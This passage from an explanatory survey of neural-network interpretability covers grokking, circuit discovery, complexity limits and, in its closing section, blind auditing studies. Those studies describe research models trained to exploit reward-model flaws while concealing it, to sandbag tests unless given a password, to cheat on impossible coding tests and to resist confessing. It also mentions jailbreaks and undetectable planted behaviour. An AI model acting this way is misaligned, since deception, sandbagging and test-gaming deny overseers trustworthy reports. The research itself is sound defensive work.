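Cutting only the input doesn't change the intact network's score, so a single lesion gives the input no importance. But the input lowers the score by 1 point when the self-connection is missing and by 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The self-connection adds 1 point when the input is present and 0 otherwise, so its value is +0.5. In the real network, too, the self-connection had a large positive value and the exciting input a negative one. Unit 0, which had seemed irrelevant, ranked as the most important unit.

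Whether that ranking is better depends on the question. Shapley values average over many heavily damaged networks, but removing only unit 0 from the intact network doesn't make it play worse. The values also measure how much a part contributes, not what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag learned what the parts do by watching the network's activity. Even 19 units have 524,288 possible combinations, so they estimated the values from a sample of 1,000 orderings of the units.

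### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success concerns modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 on reaching a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network, similar in design to a language model, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%, which is called grokking.

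According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Here is their algorithm for 3 + 4 with a limit of 5, where the right answer is 7 − 5 = 2:

1. *Place the numbers on a circle.* Each number a gets the angle wa, where w = k × 360°/5 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine.
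2. *Add the angles.* Two identities from school trigonometry do this without measuring any angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
   The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which is the point at 144°.
3. *Score every possible answer c.* The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. *Repeat with other frequencies and add the scores.*

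| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score for k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network used five frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out. With only one frequency and a limit of 113, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, barely less than the right one.

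Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The weights from the units to the outputs consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing the activations of all 433 units with the values given by their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

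Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the account left out were, on balance, slightly hurting performance. This test comes close to writing the algorithm by hand, and it gives much stronger evidence than a good label for a unit.

The account also explained why accuracy had jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies. This performance started to improve thousands of passes before the jump, so the network had built the algorithm gradually, and the jump came as it lost what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. However, the measure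 can be used only after a network has finished training, because nobody knows beforehand which frequencies the network will use.

This is not strictly a test against ground truth, because although people know what modular addition is, nobody wrote this algorithm into the network. Later researchers have also questioned parts of the account. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) pointed out that step 2 requires multiplication, and that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how a layer of ReLU units does this.

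Yip and colleagues answered this for a related kind of network, which uses what researchers call the "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" algorithm above. It finds the point midway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 3 and 4 the midpoint is at 252°, and doubling that gives 504°, or 144° again. Each ReLU unit contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve:

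∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − wc),

where θ is w(a + b) and φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, multiplied by a constant. With hundreds of units, the sum of the rectangles is close to the exact area.

Researchers still don't know which networks use which algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the first layer of a supposed clock network and found the flat disc of midpoints expected of a pizza network. They argue that the clock version doesn't occur naturally. But the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) score between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure where an earlier clock network scored 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17. These findings may be compatible, because the measure depends on a network's outputs and the disc is in its first layer. Yip and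 colleagues had already found pizza networks whose outputs look more like a clock's, because extra frequencies make up for the cases that the pizza algorithm handles badly. Researchers agree that these networks use circles to add, but they don't yet agree on every step of the addition, even though these are among the most studied small networks.

The idea has also been useful beyond toy networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same set of circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, to do ordinary sums and to answer questions like which month comes six months after August.

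### Networks built from a known program

Researchers can be certain of a network's algorithm if they write the algorithm first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", a layer of units marks each x with a 1, producing 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, producing 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so we know exactly what a good method should find.

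Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place, with no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to contain known circuits. During training they swapped activations between runs, and penalised a network whenever a swap didn't have the effect it would have in the intended circuit. They also penalised it if swapping activations outside the circuit changed the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the circuit often performed some of the computation.

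Researchers used 16 networks with known circuits to compare five automated methods for finding circuits. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat one called subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Part of the result may be due to the test networks' training, which left them with unusually small gradients, the derivatives that some of the lower-scoring methods depend on. Each network also performs only one small task, so a method that does well here might still do poorly on a language model.

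An automated method also needs a score to compare circuits. The usual one, faithfulness, measures how closely the network's outputs match the originals when all activations outside the circuit are replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this score by making altered copies of known circuits with the same number of connections and checking how often each circuit gave the full network's answers on new prompts.

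In one InterpBench task, when activations were replaced with zeros, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered copy. On average, these wrongly chosen circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the circuits ranked below them. When the replacements came from other prompts, the error rate in the same task was 1.1%. Even then, faithfulness scores misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits that four automated methods had found in real language models.

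Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacements, which change the circuit's inputs as well as removing its surroundings. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96. Their measure of a good circuit also involves replacing activations, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

### Controls with random weights

Another kind of test uses a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method gives much the same results on it as on a trained network, those results can't reflect what training added. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image network's answer. Some methods passed, but the maps from some popular ones barely changed as the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, apparently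 because these methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled the features and scored the labels, much as Tigges and colleagues had done for units. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random numbers.

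Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may be describing random networks correctly. A random network still gives the same word the same starting activations, so it can easily have a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", and such a feature is real and simple to label. They also found that features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. The scores did not reflect this difference. In the smallest models, however, the scores did separate trained from random networks to some extent, as Bricken's team had found for a one-layer model in 2023. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature comes from training, though the features of trained and random networks may still differ.

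Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had invented. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

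They also froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest on real language models. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well at making targeted changes to a model's answers. In one version, the feature patterns could move a limited distance from their random starting points, which allowed a good deal of learning, so it is misleading to call that version "random". The experiment with known features is stronger evidence, because the autoencoders' results could be checked against the right answers, and most of the autoencoders missed more than nine-tenths of them.

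### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a small test case from biology. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but they still can't tell from the map how the worm decides where to crawl.

A wiring diagram wouldn't even distinguish the counting network from the comparing network, which differ only in their weights and biases.

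A map of the worm's synapses leaves out even more. In 2017 Jonas and Kording listed what techniques for mapping nervous systems could not yet recover, including each neuron's chemical messenger and ion channels, and how the current at each synapse depends on voltage. Chemical signals can also spread outside the synapses, where a wiring diagram doesn't record them. Lindsay wrote in 2022 that experimenters have far more access to artificial networks than they have even to this worm's nervous system.

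With all of that information, biologists could simulate the worm faithfully, as the wiring and the known behaviour of transistors had made possible for the chip. Jonas and Kording expected that biologists would then be able to run and alter the simulation as they liked but would still have to explain it, the same problem the two researchers had faced with Donkey Kong.

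## Mathematical limits on what the weights can tell us

Better methods may fix many of the failures in these tests. Other limits apply to any method because they follow from the mathematics of networks. How much these limits matter in practice depends on each proof's assumptions, and some of the proofs about circuits rest on unproven conjectures.

### What the size of a weight means

In the counting network, suppose we double both weights into h1, along with its bias, which is zero anyway. We then halve the weight from h1 to the output. The network becomes

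h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 0.5·h1 − 2·h2

and gives the same output as before for every possible input. The same trick works with any positive number c, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z).

The size of a single weight therefore means nothing by itself. In the original network, the weights into the output are 1 and −2, so h2 might seem to matter twice as much as h1. If we multiply the weights and bias into h2 by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, the weights into the output become 1 and −0.5, and now h1 seems to matter twice as much. The product of the weights along a path doesn't change. For the path from x1 through h2 to the output, it is 1 × −2 = −2 in the original network and 4 × −0.5 = −2 in the new one.

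The gated units in language models have the activation SiLU(g) × u. If we flip the sign of every weight into u and every weight out of the unit, the model behaves exactly as before, so it is arbitrary which of the unit's two poles we call positive.

Rescaling also changes the effect of some interventions. Removing h2 has the same effect in both versions, but holding it at 1 subtracts 2 from the output in the original network and 0.5 in the rescaled one.

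Doerig and colleagues point out that rescaling can change how well a network matches brain data. In the original counting network, the activations of h1 and h2 are (0, 0) with no input on, (1, 0) with one on and (2, 1) with both on. The distance from the second pattern to the third is 1.4 times the distance from the first to the second. Multiplying h2 by 4 raises this ratio to 4.1. A method that compares these distances with distances in brain recordings could rate one version a better match than the other, though the two behave identically. Researchers can avoid this by using a method that reweights the units.

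This limit needs no unproved assumption, and it is fairly harmless to anyone who knows about it.

### Networks that have no shortcut

In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that recurrent networks can carry out any computation that a computer can. The main difficulty is that a computation may need to store a list of any length, while the network has a fixed number of units. They solved this by keeping the whole list in the digits of one activation.

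A unit whose activation s can be any fraction from 0 to 1 can store a list of bits. To add a bit b (0 or 1), the network replaces s with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Starting from 0, storing a 1 gives 0.75, and then storing a 0 gives 0.4375. To read the latest bit, another unit computes 4s − 2, raising negative results to 0 and lowering results above 1 to 1. Here 4s − 2 is −0.25, which becomes 0, the bit stored last. Replacing s with 4s − 1 − 2b then deletes that bit and brings back 0.75. Two such lists, with a fixed number of other units to control them, can serve as any computer's memory.

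In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Since recurrent networks can run any program, no method can determine, for every recurrent network, such things as whether a particular unit will ever become active. Running the network doesn't always settle the question either, because a unit that is still inactive after a million steps might become active on the next one.

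The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it assumes that activations can have unlimited digits. Real computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits. A network of 1,000 units with 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible states, so without new input it must eventually repeat a state, and anyone who ran it until then would know its whole future. Reaching that repeat could take far longer than the age of the universe. The problem doesn't arise for networks without loops, including many image networks, because they finish after a fixed number of steps.

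The proof rules out a method that works for every recurrent network, but we can still predict some of them. For example, if a recurrent unit halves its own activation at each step, its activation after t steps is the starting value divided by 2^t. Six numbers were enough to describe the state of Gao and Ganguli's linear network of 5,000 units.

Doerig and colleagues cite Siegelmann and Sontag's proof to support their view that there is no shortcut to predicting what networks, and probably brains, will do. They conclude that "this lack of simpler models justifies the use of complex ANN models". That is a reasonable answer to critics who ask why anyone would model one complicated system with another, but it depends on the brain having no shortcut for whatever we want to predict, which the proof doesn't establish. The view is also hard to reconcile with calling networks transparent, because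 if running a network were the only way to know what it will do, access to its weights would let us do little more than run it.

### Looking for the smallest circuit

We can easily predict a single output of a network without loops by running it. Finding a short explanation of how the network produces that output may be much harder. Testing every combination of just 60 hidden units would take 36 years at a billion tests a second, so researchers need a faster method.

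*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines when such methods can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers like the counting network. A sufficient circuit is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed. In the counting network, h1 alone is sufficient for three of the four cases, where it gives 0, 1 and 1, but it fails when both inputs are on. A "local" circuit has to work only for inputs the researcher specifies, while a "global" one has to work for all possible inputs.

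Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all. Most experts believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

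Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit is hard by showing how to encode a known hard problem as a network. Suppose we want to know whether a crowd contains k people who all know one another. We build a network with one input unit that is always active, one unit for each person, and one unit for each pair who know each other. Each pair unit works like h2 and is active only if the units for both people are active. The output unit is active if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are active.

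For k = 3, the output needs three active pair units. A circuit with only eight units must consist of the input, the output, three people and three pairs. Three people can form three pairs only if they all know one another, so finding the circuit means finding the group. Finding a group of three is easy, but the problem is NP-complete when k is part of the problem. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. The disguised network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

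Adolfi and colleagues went through many such questions:

| Question about a network | For specified inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | hard | harder still |
| Can removing at most u units change the output? | hard | hard |
| Can patching at most k units produce the other run's output? | hard | hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given set? | hard | hard |
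| How many sufficient circuits are there? | hard | hard |
| Which units are active for these inputs but not for those? | easy | open |
| What is one sufficient circuit, and one unit it can't do without? | easy | open |

"Hard" here means that no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP. The proofs that some questions are easy don't depend on any conjecture. The global version of the first question is harder still because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. With 100 on/off inputs, the circuit might fail in any of 2^100 cases.

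The table helps explain why labelling units has advanced faster than finding circuits. A program only has to run the network on pictures of cats and cars and compare activations to find units that respond to cats and not to cars. But it may have to consider combinations of units to find the smallest set whose removal changes an answer. Researchers looking for backup heads in GPT-2 small had already run into this problem, and the proofs suggest that no method will avoid it for every network.

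The last question in the table has a simple solution. A researcher can start with the whole network, which gives the right output, and remove units one at a time until the output is wrong. The circuit just before the last removal gives the right output, and it needs the unit that was removed last. For 1,000 units this takes at most 1,000 tests. The circuit may include many other units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, the method that did best on the InterpBench networks, is well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why it can find interesting circuits that aren't the smallest ones.

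Testing for backups is also manageable when researchers suspect only a few parts. Ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a program can try every combination however large the rest of the network is.

Explaining an output by the input can be similarly hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. Take a single unit with four inputs, each off or on, that gives 1 if 5·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 4. When all four inputs are on, x1 alone guarantees the output. For any single unit, we can find the smallest set by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the output and taking them from the top until the rest can't reverse it. In networks with several layers, the problem is as hard as the global version of finding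 a small circuit. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that it is still NP-hard with one hidden layer. So even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that complexity doesn't make an output less explainable, it can make the shortest explanation much harder to find.

### What the hardness results assume

Until 2026, many results about hard problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that needs fewer steps than this, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Its exponent grows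 roughly like n·log log n/√(log n), which is slower than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm.

None of the results in the table rests on the refuted hypothesis. The new algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time, so they leave P ≠ NP open. They also won't speed up the search for circuits in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

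The refutation does weaken the support for one group of results. A hard problem can become manageable if its difficulty depends only on a quantity k that stays small. For a network with 1,000 units and k = 10, a method that takes 2^k × 1,000 steps needs about a million, while one that takes 1,000^k needs 10^30. Adolfi and colleagues proved that for most of their hard questions, keeping the network's depth and the circuit's size small doesn't give a method of the faster kind. These proofs assume another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which would have followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture has lost that support, but nobody has refuted it, and researchers still use it. In November, *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) relied on it for a new result about logical formulas.

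P ≠ NP is itself unproved. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believe it. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed. The same was true of two other conjectures in the notes, about adding triples of numbers and finding shortest routes, but AI has since helped to refute both. A more important reason in the notes is that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would lead to fast methods for every problem in NP, and the two refuted conjectures had no comparable support.

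Even if P ≠ NP, the proofs show only that no fast method works for every network. A particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. We wouldn't expect a network trained to recognise dogs to encode a puzzle about who knows whom, for example. SAT is also NP-complete, yet existing programs handle many practical cases reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these programs to find local circuits, because any NP-complete problem can be translated into SAT.

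They accept that trained networks may have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't behave like the network. This evidence is fairly weak, because the methods could also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the misleading faithfulness scores that Geng and colleagues found. But a network's maker may have deliberately made it hard to analyse. Under cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

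Redundancy is one kind of structure that could help. If many circuits in a network can do the same job, a search is more likely to find one of them, but it's less clear which one explains what the network does.

### More than one explanation that fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network meets researchers' standards. They trained a network on the same task as the counting network, detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, but gave it two hidden layers of three units each. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

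They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every case right. For each unit in these 85, they then looked for every simple logical test, such as "at least one is on", that fitted its activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The other checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for units that could represent its steps, then swapped activations between runs to see whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The two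 algorithms are similar to those in the counting and comparing networks, but here a single network passed the test for both.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because this experiment left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

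Méloux and colleagues couldn't try every circuit in a realistic network, but they examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These counts don't depend on any conjecture about hard problems, because a program checked the circuits one by one. It's less certain that we can learn much from them about language models, which are far larger and do many more tasks.

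Some of the interpretations are probably less impressive than they sound. With only a few different inputs, a unit takes only a few values, and several thresholds may separate "off" from "on". In the counting network, h1 is 0, 1 or 2, so it means "at least one is on" if the threshold is below 1 and "both are on" if the threshold is above 1. The second reading fails here because h2 also means "both are on", and that fact alone doesn't determine the output. In a network with more units, another unit might supply the missing information and make the second reading work.

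Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having several valid explanations may be harmless. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Likewise, someone who wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that works.

This seems right for explanations that agree about everything we want to predict, including new inputs and the effects of changes. Knowing that each circuit works alone isn't enough, because that doesn't show which one the intact network uses. If an engineer tries to stop a behaviour by removing one of two circuits that can each produce it, the other may still produce it.

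Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

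## Blind tests: does access help people find things out?

An explanation of a network can be useful even if it is incomplete or other explanations also fit. It may help someone discover a fact about the network that they couldn't have learned by talking to it. The natural way to check this is a blind test, in which the organisers know the fact, the investigators don't, and only some of the investigators get access to the network's units and connections.

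### A model with a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden aim then looked for worrying behaviour and tried to work out its cause.

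Three of the four teams succeeded. All three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, specially designed conversations with the model, and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

This result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. The data alone might have been enough, since finding many documents about flaws in reward models is a strong hint. In a later online discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had turned out to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in this game. Marks took this to show that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than researchers had realised. However,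 many companies publish a model's weights without its training data.

### Adding innocent models

An investigator given a single suspicious model can guess that there is something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made guessing harder by including models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five language models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

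A second team of three or four people had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

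Access did provide some useful evidence. The team's probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. Transcripts were much less informative. But odd habits in models that weren't sandbagging also set off the probes, and the team struggled to decide which results to trust.

Changing the weights worked best. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. A developer could use this to remove sandbagging without detecting it or knowing how it works. It was less useful for detection because some models that weren't sandbagging improved too. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may also be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. They had only one investigating team, so they can't estimate how often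 such methods would succeed.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents, which can start afresh each time, as investigators.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for such agents to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stricter one for the rest.

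The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and ran the agent 16 times on each target in each set-up.

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools treated the target as a black box in the strict sense, using only its inputs and outputs:

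- The target continued a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format (58.0%).
- The target wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%).
- The tool supplied the first words of the target's reply, and the target had to carry on from there (51.6%).

In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent used the same three techniques without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone.

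Five other tools read or changed the target's activations. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On average, their effect depended on how the target had been trained:

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confessing | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
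|---|---|---|
| documents | milder | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| conversations | milder | almost the same |
| documents | stricter | 3.5 points lower |
| conversations | stricter | 3.8 points lower |

An extra tool could make the agent worse at investigating, even though the agent was free to ignore it, because the agent spent part of its limited budget on false leads. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have. With that tool, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

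Sometimes the tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces the expected test answers and does nothing else. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

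In other cases, internal access clearly helped. One document-trained model's answers are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discuss specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The best black-box tools tried many prompts, and the agent could suggest topics for them. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle examined the target's activations on the same 50 general prompts every time, and a behaviour that appears only in discussions of specific laws may barely affect those activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. They measured how much these tools helped one small model, and the activations could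 contain much more useful information than it obtained.

### Reading what a model was trained on

None of AuditBench's internal tools compared the target with the model it was made from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this comparison can be very revealing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. Their method has three steps:

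1. *Subtract.* Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, calculate the average difference δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original), where h is the list of activations in the middle layer.
2. *Translate.* Use the model itself to find the words that δ corresponds to most closely.
3. *Steer.* Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

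The web text can reveal the change even though it has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, because some changes shift a unit's activation on every input. Suppose someone retrains the counting network and the bias of h1 rises from 0 to 0.5. In the four cases, h1 is now 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average difference is 0.5 for h1 and 0 for h2, so we can see where the change is without knowing what the retraining was for. If the retraining had changed the network's response to only one rare input, the average would barely change.

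One of the models had learned to favour cats, although it was fine-tuned only on lists of numbers. Its δ translated into "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cozy coffee for cat lovers.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one was the model that favoured cats. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models. All the agents could question both the fine-tuned model and the original. Another language model graded their answers from 1 to 5, with 2 for roughly the right subject and 4 or 5 for specific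 details.

| What the agent could use | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is the strongest result for internal access in any of these tests. The agents without access were allowed ten times as many questions and still did far worse. They did well only on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly state the game being played.

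Minder and colleagues don't expect the method to do as well on ordinary models, and most of their paper's warnings are about this. The models in their test had been fine-tuned on a large amount of text about one narrow subject, and they seem to have learned to represent that subject whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations' component along δ with the original model's values. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried, but improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them, which suggests that the constant shift was a kind of overfitting.

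The traces also faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well after the mixing, so the traces may have faded partly because there was less to detect. Models with broad training in how to chat showed few traces or none. An investigator looking for an aim that a model had picked up in ordinary training would probably find much less evidence of it.

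This may also help explain AuditBench's results, where internal tools helped with models trained on invented documents. Minder and colleagues made most of their models the same way.

### Detecting harmful requests

A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful. Researchers can use labelled examples to test whether a readable account of the activations is more useful for this than the activations themselves. The test isn't blind, because the researchers already have the labels.

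In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a language model. One was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained to give harmful requests high scores. The other was a classifier that could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar requests, because a linear probe can use any accidental pattern in the training examples, while a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features might learn what really makes a request harmful.

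They trained both kinds on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests used "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to answer when it should refuse. The jailbreaks in the test did not appear in the training examples. Some test examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

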